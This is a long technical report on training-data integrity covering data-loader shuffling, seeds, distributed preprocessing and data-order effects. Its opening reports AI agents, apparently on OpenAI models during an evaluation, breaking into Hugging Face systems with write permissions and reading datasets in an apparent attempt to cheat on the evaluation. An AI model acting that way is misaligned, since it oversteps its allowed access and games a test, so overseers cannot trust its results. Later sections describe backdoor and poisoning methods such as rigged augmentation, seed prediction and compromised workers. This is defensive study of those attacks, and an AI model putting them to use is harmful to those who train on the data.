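AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July 2026, and the company shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI has since confirmed in a technical report that the agents were running on its models during an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. Its fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested they held challenges and solutions related to the evaluation.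 They also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation, which would give them a reason to read datasets but no obvious reason to change any.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described its container images and published packages as "verified clean", but reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. It did not mention comparing stored datasets with earlier hashes. The later summary adds that no customer-facing datasets were affected beyond the five.

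*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) notes that the agents obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its source code and no database write from the machines it examined, and the article warns against applying these findings more broadly. For a training team, the remaining doubt is probably small. A team that had recorded SHA-256 hashes of its files before 11 July could remove that doubt by downloading the same revision again and comparing the hashes. A team that streamed its data during those three days could check what the Hub holds now, but not what its workers received.

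## How the training order is generated

Matching hashes confirm that a team has the right files, but the data loader still has to set the order in which it reads the 10 million sequences in them. Ideally, it uses a *uniform shuffle*, in which every possible order is equally likely.

No loader achieves this literally, because a seed has far fewer possible values than the data have orders. The documentation for *perm* (pkg.go.dev, 2016), a shuffling package for the Go programming language, notes that even a 128-bit key can't produce every order of more than 34 items. This hardly matters if the orders the loader can produce have no pattern that affects training.

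A more practical standard is that each batch should resemble a random draw from the whole dataset. Under a uniform shuffle of the example run, a batch of 1,000 sequences has about a (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of missing any given one of the 1,000 shards, so a typical batch contains sequences from about 632 shards. That count would rarely vary by more than 30 in either direction.

### Full permutations

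The most direct method gives every sequence a random number and sorts the sequences by it. With a good random number generator, the resulting order is as close to uniformly random as any seeded method can make it. The sorted list for the example run takes 40 megabytes. For Guide Labs's 268 million sequences, Madsen estimated that the list would take about a gigabyte of space and a minute to compute. He considered this feasible, but not at much larger scales.

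Reading the data is the bigger problem, because neighbours in the schedule usually sit in different shards and each step needs about 1,000 scattered reads. A team can avoid this by storing the data in shuffled order. Jane Street's *how to shuffle a big dataset* describes a method for data that don't fit in memory. The first pass reads the data from start to end and puts each item on a randomly chosen pile. The second pass loads one pile at a time, shuffles it in memory and writes it out. The result is an unbiased permutation because the two passes are equivalent to giving each item a random number and sorting by it, with the first pass sorting by the leading digits and the second by the rest.

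The loader can then read the shards from first to last. But each new order requires rewriting all 164 gigabytes, and anyone who can write to the files can change the order too.

### Shard shuffles and buffers

Many loaders shuffle the data only partially. They shuffle the list of shards, read each shard from start to end, and pass the sequences through a buffer in memory. When the training loop needs a sequence, the loader takes a random one from the buffer and replaces it with the next one from the stream. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, has a shuffler of this kind that holds 10,000 samples by default. According to its documentation, a full shuffle needs a buffer at least as large as the dataset.

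In the example run, 10,000 sequences make up one shard. With a single reader, a typical batch would come from seven or eight shards instead of 632. If each of the 100 ranks read its own ten shards through its own buffer, a typical batch would come from roughly 300. A buffer also can't move a sequence earlier by more than the buffer's length, so with a single reader, the sequences in the last shard on the list could appear only in the last 20 of the 10,000 steps.

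Mosaic Streaming mixes samples more widely. By default, it shuffles them in blocks of at least 262,144, or about 26 of the example's shards. MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.shuffle.py1e* describes the default algorithm, which scatters each shard's samples over a limited range. A comment in the code describes the tradeoff as "slightly lower shuffle quality" in return for more even downloads. MosaicML warns that unshuffled data can cause loss spikes or make training diverge, but users have to switch shuffling on.

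Levanter, the software that Marin trains with, can imitate a buffer by cutting the data into long stretches and shuffling within each one. According to Levanter's *Data Loader Design*, this lets training start while the software is still preparing later data. However, no sequence can be moved out of its own stretch.

How thoroughly a team shuffles its data depends partly on speed, because more thorough shuffling slows loading. Ray's *Shuffling Data*, the guide to another data-processing library, advises users whose models are sensitive to shuffling to increase shuffle quality until loading can only just keep up with training.

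### A formula for each position

A loader can avoid both the list and the buffer by calculating which sequence belongs at each position. The simplest formula multiplies the position by a fixed step, adds an offset and takes the remainder after division by the size of the dataset:

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

If the step a has no common factor with N other than 1, the formula visits every sequence exactly once. Programmers call this ordering an affine or linear congruential permutation.

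Suppose the example run uses a step of 2,500,001 and no offset. Position i then reads sequence (2,500,001 × i) mod 10,000,000, so the first five sequences are 0, 2,500,001, 5,000,002, 7,500,003 and 4. After every four reads, the loader has gone once round the dataset and is four sequences past where it began. The first ten batches therefore come entirely from shards 0, 250, 500 and 750. The loader then moves on to shards 1, 251, 501 and 751. Each shard supplies a quarter of its sequences over ten batches and then nothing for the next 2,490.

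A coverage test would pass, because the loader reads every sequence exactly once. Hashes would match, and a second run with the same settings would give the same order. But if the publisher had grouped the shards by topic, the model would train on the topics in blocks. Counting the shards in a single batch would expose the fault, because the batch would draw on only 4 shards instead of the roughly 632 expected from a random order. Checking that the step is large would miss the fault, which arises whenever the step is close to a simple fraction of the dataset's size.

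Marin used this kind of formula for its 32-billion-parameter model because it took little compute and needed no stored tables. Levanter provided some protection against a poor shuffle by drawing a fixed share of every batch from each source, so the balance between web text and code, for example, couldn't drift. The formula could still pick similar texts from within a source.

The late jump in training loss looked to Marin like a change in the data mixture, but the team hadn't changed the mixture. Loss on held-out data stayed steady, so the model itself was unlikely to have become unstable. Marin's explanation is that a very small or very large step can produce distinct phases in the training data if the files aren't already shuffled.

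For the repeat, the team switched to a formula based on a *Feistel network*, which scrambles the bits of a number in several reversible rounds. The jump didn't recur, and the held-out losses improved on all kinds of text, though the new mathematics data and some Python code that Marin added partway through may have contributed.

A Feistel network splits the position's binary digits into a left half L and a right half R. Each round computes

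L′ = R,  R′ = L ⊕ F(R, k)

where k is a key derived from the seed, F is a function that scrambles R with that key, and ⊕ flips the bits of L wherever F's output has a 1. Madsen works through an example with 16-bit numbers. Position 42 splits into the halves 0 and 42, which become 42 and 88 after one round and 181 and 94 after four. Joined together, the final halves make 46,430, the number of the sequence to read.

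Anyone who has the keys can undo a round. The new left half is the old right half, so they can compute F again and flip the same bits back. Because each round can be undone, two positions can't lead to the same sequence, whatever F does to its input.

The example run needs 24-bit numbers, which go up to about 16.8 million. If the result is too large for the dataset, the loader can run it through the network again until it is in range, which takes fewer than two passes on average. Madsen considers five rounds plenty for a good shuffle, though cryptographic uses typically have 8 to 16.

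Other libraries generate the order differently. NVIDIA's *Permute* documents a hash-based formula in the company's biology software, while shufflish's *API reference* describes an "AffineCipher" as "a random shuffle". Mitchell and Stokes developed a statistical test for shuffling algorithms. Such a test might catch a weak formula even if its input numbers are perfectly random.

### Mixing several sources

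Language-model teams usually combine web text, code, mathematics and other sources in chosen proportions. A loader can pick a source at random for each sequence in the batch, or it can give each source a fixed number of sequences. If a source has a 2% share in the example run, random picking would give it about 20 sequences per batch, usually between 11 and 29. Levanter, which fixes the number, would give it exactly 20 in every batch.

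Taking a fixed number of sequences from each source makes batches more alike than a uniform shuffle would. Levanter's designers consider this an advantage because it reduces random variation. It also lets the loader jump to any point in the run and still use each sequence only once per pass through its source. The loader still has to shuffle the sequences within each source, and Marin's fault occurred in that shuffle.

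Weights also change how often each sequence should appear. A source with 20,000 sequences and a 2% share would fill 200,000 places over the example run, so the model would train on each of its sequences ten times. Marin deliberately gave one dataset, FLAN, ten times its natural share in the first cooldown. A check that expects every sequence once would raise false alarms on such a run, so a team needs an expected count for each source and a record of any changes to the weights. When Marin added the Python code around step 174,000, it recalculated the shares of several other sources, and nobody could reconstruct the schedule from the seed alone.

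### Identical random numbers in different workers

Loaders use random numbers to alter the data as well as to order it. Image pipelines often crop, flip or recolour each picture at random, which is called augmentation, so that the model trains on varied versions of it. For years, many PyTorch projects produced less varied images than their developers intended.

A PyTorch loader can divide this work among several processes. On Linux, it traditionally created them by forking, which copies the parent process's memory, including the state of the random number generator in NumPy, a numerical library. PyTorch seeded its own generator differently in each worker but did not reseed NumPy's, so every worker drew the same random numbers from NumPy.

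PyTorch's release notes for version 1.9 demonstrate the fault with two workers and four samples. Each worker drew 340 for its first sample and 7,512 for its second, and repeated these numbers in the next epoch. In an image pipeline, pairs of images would have received the same crop, and the crops would have repeated in every epoch.

Tanel Pärnamaa drew attention to the problem in April 2021 with a post about "a bug that plagues thousands of open-source ML projects". *the quest for prng*, a blog post written in response, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calling it a "super common super subtle bug", but argues that the behaviour is a feature.

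PyTorch's documentation had warned that workers might return identical NumPy numbers, as a user pointed out in the forum thread *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*. If Pärnamaa's count is even roughly right, the warning did not prevent the problem. In another thread, *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader?*, one participant blamed NumPy and thought the problem was easy to work around, while another was still looking for a clean solution.

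Since version 1.9, PyTorch has given NumPy a separate seed in every worker. The developers decided against reusing the seed of Python's built-in generator because, as PyTorch's *[DataLoader] Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding* explains, both generators use the same algorithm and would have produced identical sequences. PyTorch instead scrambles the run's base seed together with the worker's number, and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data._utils.worker* shows that version 2.7 still did this. The developers noted that this fix doesn't cover other libraries' generators.

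Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022) treats the fault as a security issue. The firm wrote a rule for Semgrep, an automatic code checker, that warns when a PyTorch dataset uses NumPy's random number generator. The rule, *numpy-in-pytorch-datasets*, classifies the fault as a use of insufficiently random values and rates its impact as low.

The usual data checks would not have caught the problem. The stored images were intact and arrived in the right order, and a team has no recorded hash to check a randomly cropped image against. To find the problem, the team would have had to compare the random choices made by different workers.

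Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), summarised in the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), describes a related fault in the training of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model. Several accelerators shared the work of each layer, and all started from the same random seed when each should have had its own. The team found the error after training on a trillion tokens and had to restart the run. Shuffling has the opposite requirement, because ranks that compute the schedule separately need the same seed to agree on it.

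### The generator as a target

An attacker could cause faults like these on purpose. Prabhu and colleagues divide attacks on randomness by whether they target the source of the seed, a library that supplies random numbers, or the training framework. They also surveyed how software picks a seed if the user doesn't, and found wide differences. The table also includes Mosaic Streaming, whose default comes from MosaicML's documentation.

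| Software | Default seed |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | Randomness from the operating system, except on 32-bit Windows, where it uses the system time |
| TensorFlow | Randomness from the operating system |
| NumPy | Randomness from the operating system |
| JAX | None; the user has to supply one |
| TensorFlow's version of Keras | A random number from 1 to 1 billion |
| Keras | The fixed text "global_seed" |
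| Mosaic Streaming | 9176 |

A fixed seed makes a run easy to repeat, but it also lets an attacker who knows the software and the size of the dataset work out the order. The simplified code that Madsen published uses the epoch number as the seed. Knowing the order would help an attacker who can tamper with only a few reads pick the right ones. Someone who can choose the seed has more power, since they can try many seeds and keep the one whose order suits them best, unless the team has committed to a seed in advance.

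Seeds based on the clock are barely safer. Prabhu and colleagues describe how the privacy system TensorFlow Federated uses the server's time to seed the random noise that hides individual users' data. An attacker who can narrow the start time to a ten-second window has only about 10 million microsecond timestamps to try, and can test them offline. The seed of a shuffle generated the same way would be just as easy to find if the attacker could see which samples arrived in a few batches.

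A weak generator can be predicted even if its seed is secret. With the affine formula, subtracting one sequence number from the next reveals the step, and therefore the rest of the order. PyTorch's default generator on CPUs, the Mersenne Twister, is much harder to predict, but attackers can reconstruct its internal state if they observe enough of its output. A Feistel network with a cryptographic function inside it should resist this if it has enough rounds and a long, secret key. The loader needs only one calculation per sequence, so the extra computation would be negligible compared with training.

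An attacker who replaces a library doesn't need to predict anything. Prabhu and colleagues cite Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, who showed that a tampered NumPy could make a model appear more robust than it was. They also cite Rance and colleagues on rigged augmentation, which can plant a hidden trigger while preserving the model's accuracy. Signed software packages help against replacements, but not against weaknesses in the official release.

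Prabhu and colleagues propose a defence called RNGGuard, which first searches a framework's source code for every function that depends on random numbers. When training starts, it replaces PyTorch's random functions with its own versions, and if the program hasn't supplied a generator, it creates one seeded by the operating system. The team training the model then has to record that seed to be able to recompute the training order later. An optional mode tests the numbers as the program draws them and warns if a sample of 100 deviates too far from the expected distribution.

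The researchers measured how much RNGGuard slowed the training of a small image classifier. One epoch took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds with the replaced functions and 132 seconds with continuous testing. In a separate, privacy-protected set-up, testing only every tenth sequence of numbers, in parallel with training, cut an epoch from 571 seconds to 108, still about twice the time without RNGGuard. At the warning threshold, a sound generator will fail about one test in 100, so a long run would produce many false alarms.

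RNGGuard detected an attack in which the researchers altered the function that sets a model's initial weights. They didn't try RNGGuard on a rigged shuffle, where the result would depend on which numbers it tested. In the stride example, the first 100 sequence numbers cluster around four values, and a standard test would flag them, but over the full run every number appears exactly once, so the distribution is perfectly even. RNGGuard might never test those numbers, because a loader with its own formula can compute all 10 million positions without calling PyTorch's random functions.

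## Dividing and preparing data across distributed workers

After the loader selects the 1,000 sequences for a step, the cluster divides them among its ranks. In the example run, each of the 100 ranks holds a full copy of the model and processes ten sequences, which is called data parallelism. Very large models don't fit on one accelerator, so teams also split the model itself across ranks. Ranks that hold different parts of the same copy need the same sequences. If each copy in the example run were split across four ranks, there would be 25 groups, and each group would process 40 sequences.

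Teams can also cut a long sequence into stretches and give each stretch to a different rank. Sun and colleagues describe a 16-GPU job that combines all these methods. The job needs only four different slices of data per step, and four GPUs receive each slice.

### Separate preprocessing machines

Preparing audio takes 300 times as much computation per token as preparing text, according to Zhao and colleagues. Data can also take up far more space once decoded. Sun and colleagues measured a robot-training recording that took up 2.5 mebibytes in its most compressed form and 22.2 gibibytes after processing. Many teams therefore prepare such data during the training run, sometimes on separate machines.

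ByteDance's MegaScale-Data splits this work among three kinds of program. A Source Loader reads one dataset, or part of one, and decodes individual samples. A Data Constructor packs samples into batches for a group of ranks. A single Planner decides which samples to use and where they go. The programs exchange messages in this order:

1. A training process requests data from its Data Constructor.
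2. The Data Constructor requests samples from all the Source Loaders.
3. The Source Loaders request a plan from the Planner.
4. The Planner collects the number, source and length of every sample waiting in the Source Loaders' buffers, and draws up the plan from these details.
5. The Source Loaders release the chosen samples and refill their buffers. The Data Constructor packs the samples and divides them among its ranks.

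The Planner spreads long samples evenly across ranks so that no rank delays the others. It relies on what the Source Loaders report, so a compromised loader could influence the plan by reporting false sample lengths.

MegaScale-Data keeps records mainly to recover from failures. It saves the Planner's state often and the Source Loaders' large buffers less often. If a Source Loader fails, a standby takes over, and the system replays the Planner's recent decisions to bring the standby up to date. Sun and colleagues, who built a competing system, point out that MegaScale-Data keeps no lasting history of batches. Zhao and colleagues suggest computing the plan for every step in advance when the data mixture is predictable. A team could then compare what the ranks received with a complete schedule.

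In BatchWeave, the system from Sun and colleagues, preprocessing workers called producers write finished global batches to an object store. Ranks can't read a batch until a producer lists it in a manifest, a numbered file giving each batch's step, location and layout. To add a batch, a producer copies the current manifest, appends its own entry and saves the result under the next number. If that number is already taken, the producer adds its entry to the other producer's manifest and tries again. Each rank reads its own slice of the next batch in the manifest.

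The order of batches therefore depends partly on which producer finishes first, so nobody can recompute it from a seed, but the manifest records it. Once every rank has saved a checkpoint beyond a batch, however, the system may delete that batch and the old manifests. In a test of 1,010 steps, deletion reduced peak storage from 34.9 to 9.8 gibibytes. A team that wants evidence for a later audit has to keep the files or copy them elsewhere.

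The design also assumes that producers may crash but won't act maliciously. The object store checks only that a manifest's number is unused, so a compromised producer could apparently publish a manifest that omits or reorders other producers' unread batches.

### Crashes, restarts and changes of size

Large jobs restart often. Böther and colleagues cite a projection that a job on 16,000 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours on average. At that rate, a two-month run would fail about 800 times, and each restart could skip or repeat data.

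A loader that saves the wrong position skips data, but a crashed preprocessing worker is more likely to cause repeats, because its replacement has no record of how far it got and restarts from an earlier point. BatchWeave avoids this by saving each worker's position in the manifest, the same file that publishes its batches, so the replacement can continue from there.

Changing the number of ranks can do more damage. Suppose each of the 100 ranks in the example run reads its own ten shards, and the cluster loses half its machines after step 5,000. The run resumes on 50 ranks, each of which has 20 shards and processes 20 sequences per step. A naive loader might start every rank halfway through its shards because the run is half finished.

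But each new rank has ten shards from one old rank and ten from another, and each old rank had read only its first five. A new rank that starts halfway therefore skips five unread shards and reads five others a second time. Across the cluster, 2.5 million sequences are never read and 2.5 million are read twice. The run still processes 10 million sequences, and each one matches its hash.

Packing adds another difficulty, because the contents of the next batch depend on documents the worker has already seen. Böther and colleagues describe a program that packs items of size 3 into two bins of size 10. If one bin starts half full, the program fills bins at the same rate but never gets back in sync with a run that started with both bins empty. A restart that loses one half-filled bin can therefore change every later batch.

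### Elastic determinism

A loader has elastic determinism if a run gets the same sequence of global batches however many machines it uses. The term comes from Mosaic Streaming, which provides this property for datasets where the loader can look up the samples for any step directly. Böther and colleagues built Zephon to extend it to data that workers split, filter or pack during the run.

Zephon divides the data into a fixed number of *lanes*, each a separate stream with its own order. With 100 lanes in the example run, each lane would supply ten sequences to every global batch. In a cluster of 100 ranks, each rank would read one lane, and in a cluster of 50, each would read two. A lane supplies the same ten sequences at a given step whichever rank reads it. In general, if N is the size of the global batch, L the number of lanes and G the number of ranks that take separate data, each lane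 supplies N/L samples per step, and L must be a multiple of G. The example run could therefore move to 50, 25 or 20 ranks, but Zephon wouldn't guarantee the same batches on 60.

Within a lane, many workers may process samples in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Zephon prevents this from affecting the batches by making every decision that depends on earlier samples, such as which documents to pack together, in a single thread called an accumulator. It numbers each piece of work before sending it to a worker and puts the results back in numerical order. Operations that use random numbers must take their seed from the data they process, so their results don't depend on which worker runs them.

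Zephon's checkpoints list the samples that were still in the pipeline and the last one delivered from each lane. After a restart, Zephon runs those samples through the pipeline again and discards any that the ranks had already received. To avoid replaying the whole run, it empties the packing bins at fixed points in the data, so that nothing before the latest of these points affects what follows. In a test, the checkpoints stayed at about 3 mebibytes between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

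In a test with a 1-billion-parameter text model, Böther and colleagues resumed training on different numbers of GPUs after a fault. With a standard loader, each number of GPUs gave a different loss curve. With Zephon, the curves overlapped, and matching SHA hashes confirmed that the global batches were identical.

The researchers then trained the model on 20 billion tokens with 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs, and repeated the experiment with a second seed. The table shows the average gap between the best and worst benchmark scores, in percentage points:

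| Benchmark suite | Standard loader | Zephon | Smallest difference treated as meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM Core | 0.922 | 0.061 | 0.2 |
| FineWeb | 0.555 | 0.007 | about 0.15 |

The researchers used only two seeds and were testing their own software. But the standard loader's gaps are about four times the size researchers would normally consider a real difference between datasets.

Zephon's guarantee covers the batches but not the weights, because different numbers of GPUs add up gradients in different orders and so produce different rounding errors. The guarantees also reduced the loader's peak speed by 16% on text and 22% on images with text, compared with a stripped-down version. Zephon runs its workers on the training machines, and the researchers left elastic determinism across separate preprocessing machines to future work.

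Without determinism, tampering is harder to detect. If an ordinary restart changes the batches, the team can't work out what a given batch should have contained, and a substituted sample looks like another effect of the restart. Benchmark scores don't help much either, because an attack that lowers a score by half a point has a smaller effect than a change in GPU count can have. With elastic determinism, the team can rebuild a batch on a few spare machines and compare its hash with the one logged during the run. Matching hashes would not rule out malicious code in the loader, though, since that code could produce the same altered batches on any number of machines.

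### What a compromised worker can change

How much one compromised program can do depends on where it sits. In the example run, the possibilities would include these:

| Compromised program | What it handles | Share of the global batch |
|---|---|---|
| The only preprocessing worker for one rank | That rank's ten sequences at every step | 1% |
| One of four workers that prepare a rank's batches in turn | The rank's ten sequences at every fourth step | 1% at those steps |
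| Source Loader for a dataset with a 2% share | About 20 sequences per step | About 2% |
| Planner in MegaScale-Data | Sample numbers, sources and lengths, but no contents | Chooses all 1,000 sequences but can't edit them |
| One of 32 equally busy BatchWeave producers | About 312 complete batches over the run | 100% at those steps |

Even a worker that serves a single rank handles 100,000 sequences, or 1% of the data, over the run. A targeted attack probably needs far fewer, since Carlini and colleagues altered only 1,000 images in LAION-400M. However, their image-and-text model isn't directly comparable with a language model.

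A compromised worker can alter a sample after it has passed every storage check. Once sequence 4,217 has passed the fs-verity check and is in the worker's memory, malicious code can replace some of its tokens before passing it to the rank. The rank trains on the altered version, and the program then reuses the memory that held it. The stored shard never changes, so every later hash check of it will pass.

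Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, recommend enforcing read-only access to datasets, since training normally only needs to read them. They note that augmentation changes samples only temporarily and writes nothing back. Read-only access protects the stored data, including for other teams that use it, but it doesn't stop a worker from altering a sample after reading it. The altered sample still contributes to a gradient, and its effect remains in the weights.

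To catch the change, the team has to check the data after the last worker that could alter it. For already tokenized, fixed-length sequences, the rank can hash what it receives and compare the hash with the recorded one. No recorded hash exists for a packed, cropped or decoded sample, so the team would have to repeat the preprocessing on a separate machine and compare the outputs. BatchWeave makes this easier because the finished batch stays in the object store for a while. In most other designs, the team has to save a copy or a hash as the batch arrives.

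### Rigged augmentation

Malicious code can reach a worker without a break-in if the team installs it as part of a library. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed that a rigged image-augmentation library could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The stored dataset stays clean, and the attacker sees the training samples but not the model.

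In the simplest version of the attack, the augmentation library rotates some images by 45 degrees and changes their labels to class 0. The model learns to put any image rotated that way in class 0. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, this worked on 100% of rotated test images. Accuracy on normal images was 94.7%, against 94.4% without the attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. Comparing labels before and after augmentation would expose the attack, unless the library used a method such as CutMix, which blends two images and legitimately changes labels.

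A second attack does not change the labels. Some augmentation tools use a neural network to generate new variants of each image, and Rance and colleagues trained such a network to add the trigger. The malicious behaviour is in the network's weights, so reading the library's code would not reveal it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best version triggered the backdoor 99.7% of the time, but it did obvious damage, cutting normal accuracy from 99.3% to 83.3%.

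The third attack changes neither the labels nor the range of images that the library can produce. AugMix, a genuine augmentation method, applies several random transformations to each image and blends the results in random proportions. The attacker chooses those proportions instead of drawing them at random. A surrogate model computes the gradient that a batch with the trigger in it would produce, and the attacker searches for blending settings w that make a clean batch produce nearly the same gradient:

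minimise over w: ‖∇L(B_trigger) − ∇L(AugMix(B_clean; w))‖ᵖ

Here ∇L is the surrogate's gradient on a batch, and p sets how the search measures the difference. Each batch took 200 rounds of adjustment. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model normally for ten epochs and then gave it ten rigged batches of 128 images. The model then gave the attacker's answer for 95.8% of images with the trigger, while its normal accuracy fell from 83.8% to 79.1%.

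All three experiments used small image models, so the same settings may not work on a large language model. The third attack also slows training noticeably and leaves visible search code in the library. Deriving the random settings from a seed by a fixed rule allows a more reliable check than reading the code. The attacker can then no longer choose the settings undetected, because a second machine running a trusted copy of AugMix with the same seed would produce different images.

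### Training on strangers' machines

Some projects train models over the internet on computers that belong to volunteers or paid strangers. Each participant runs the data loading, preprocessing and training on their own computer, so the organisers can't inspect these steps directly.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model trained across the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run was "permissionless", meaning that anyone with suitable hardware, normally at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, could join without approval. The Bittensor blockchain coordinated the participants. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Psyche project, were also trained across the internet, but their organisers admitted only approved participants.

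For Covenant-72B, the organisers tokenized the data in advance and put the shards in an object store, partly to keep assignments consistent for checking. Every participant gets a subset of the data, which may overlap with other people's, and downloads its shards ahead of time. In each round, a participant takes 30 training steps on its own, with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 11.8 million tokens in total. It then computes the overall change in the weights:

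Δ = θ_start − θ_end

The participant uploads a compressed version of Δ, called a pseudo-gradient, which keeps only 64 of every 4,096 values. A program called a validator chooses which uploads to use, and all participants apply the average of the chosen ones to their copies of the model.

The validator judges participants by these uploads. As *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) puts it, the scheme rewards them "purely based on analysis of their compressed pseudo-gradients". To test whether someone trained on the assigned data, the validator applies the upload to the model and measures how far the loss falls on a small batch D:

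gain(D) = L(D; θ_before) − L(D; θ_after)

It does this once with data assigned to the participant and once with random data assigned to others. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on unrelated text, so an honest participant should show a larger gain on the assigned data. If the gain on the random data is larger, the participant gets a negative score. The test also discourages participants from copying each other's uploads, because a copy would reflect data assigned to someone else.

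To save computation, the validator runs these loss tests on only some participants in each round. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which describes the scoring system, reports that scores vary greatly from step to step but that participants' relative performance is consistent. The validator therefore keeps a running ranking. It also rescales uploads relative to their median size, so that no participant can dominate the average by sending a very large one.

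The test gives statistical evidence that the assigned data had some effect, which is much weaker than checking hashes. A participant who trained on all the assigned data and added a few hundred poisoned texts would probably still pass, because the gain on the assigned data would still be larger. The validator also can't detect the order of sequences within the 30 steps, or modest omissions and repeats. Compression may make the test even less precise, because participants save the values they don't send and add them to later uploads, so an upload partly reflects data from earlier rounds.

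Even when every participant is honest, it can be uncertain how much data a distributed run has covered. The same scoring system was used earlier in a permissionless run that trained Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, for 20,000 rounds. The organisers could only estimate the total training data, at between 100 and 200 billion tokens, because they didn't control how much each participant processed. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* also reports simulations of the scoring system, which focused on whether it gives higher ratings to participants who train on more data and lower ratings to those whose copies drift from the shared model. Neither question covers a participant who trains properly on the assigned shards but secretly adds something else.

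## Why the order of data changes the trained model

The order that Covenant-72B's validator can't see matters because each batch's gradient depends on where earlier batches have moved the weights.

### Two batches in two orders

Consider a model with a single weight, θ, and two batches of data. Batch A has the gradient θ − 1, so it pulls the weight towards 1. Batch B has the gradient 4(θ + 1), so it pulls the weight towards −1, and more strongly. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

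If A comes first, its gradient is −1 and the weight moves to 0.1. B's gradient at that point is 4.4, so the weight ends at −0.34. If B comes first, its gradient is 4 and the weight moves to −0.4. A's gradient there is −1.4, so the weight ends at −0.26. Both runs used each batch once, but the final weights differ by 0.08. The combined loss is lowest at a weight of −0.6, so the run that started with A ended with a lower loss.

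Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a general formula for such differences, and Shumailov and colleagues used it to explain their attacks. Two steps are enough to see where it comes from. Let g_A and g_B be the batches' gradients at the starting weights θ₀. Training on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. This changes B's gradient to roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A, where H_B is the curvature of B's loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the weights move. After both steps,

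θ₂ ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

If B goes first, the first-order term, the one multiplied by η, is still the same sum. But the second-order term, multiplied by η², becomes η²H_A g_B. In the example, A's curvature is 1 and B's is 4:

| Order | First-order term | Second-order term | Predicted end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −0.3 | 0.01 × 4 × (−1) = −0.04 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
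| B, then A | −0.3 | 0.01 × 1 × 4 = +0.04 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

The prediction is exact because both gradients are straight-line functions of θ. In a real network it is an approximation. For m batches, it becomes

θₘ ≈ θ₀ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ

For every pair of batches, the last sum has a term that multiplies the later batch's curvature by the earlier batch's gradient. The example run of 10,000 steps has about 50 million such pairs, and the order of the batches determines which batch in each pair comes first. Shumailov and colleagues' attacks target this sum. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, so they rank data by loss instead, on the grounds that large errors usually come with large gradients.

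Moving samples between batches of equal size also leaves the first-order term unchanged, because every sample still contributes once. Repeating some samples and omitting others does change it, so an attacker who can do this doesn't have to rely on the smaller second-order effect.

The formula holds only while the number of steps times the learning rate is small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". It explains how order affects a short stretch of training but can't predict the outcome of a whole run. It also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate, which language-model teams rarely use.

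### Memory in the optimizer

Most language models are trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and Adam's rule uses running averages of past gradients and of their squares. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, Sweeney (2026) shows that this kind of memory can make the effect of data order proportional to the learning rate η instead of η².

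Momentum alone is enough to cause this. The optimizer keeps an average m of recent gradients and moves the weights along it:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g,  θ ← θ − ηm

With the usual momentum coefficient β of 0.9, each gradient continues to change the model's parameters for many steps. After K steps, the batch in position r has a total weight of 1 − β^(K−r+1), so earlier batches count for more. With two batches, the first has a weight of 0.19 and the second 0.1.

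In the example, starting with m = 0, training on A and then B now ends at −0.021, while B and then A ends at −0.066. The order changes the distance travelled by a factor of three. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 shrinks the gap between the two endpoints about tenfold, from 0.044 to 0.0045. Without momentum, the same cut shrinks the gap a hundredfold, from 0.08 to 0.0008.

Adam also divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. The same gradient therefore moves the weight less if it follows a series of large ones.

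Sweeney tested the theory on Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, by fine-tuning it on two kinds of text in both orders at several learning rates. Without momentum, the order effect grew with the learning rate to the power of 1.988, close to the predicted 2. With momentum, the power was 0.998. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, found that optimizer memory played a similar role in image models, where clearing the optimizer's stored averages between two blocks of training neutralised the order effect.

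Sweeney's result applies to a short stretch of training, and much of the momentum effect should fade in a long run. A batch's weight exceeds 0.9 once more than 20 further steps have passed, wherever it started, so early and late batches end up with nearly the same weight, except for the last few dozen in the run. Adam's average of squared gradients usually reaches back over more steps than its momentum does, so its effect may take longer to fade.

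### When the model sees a batch

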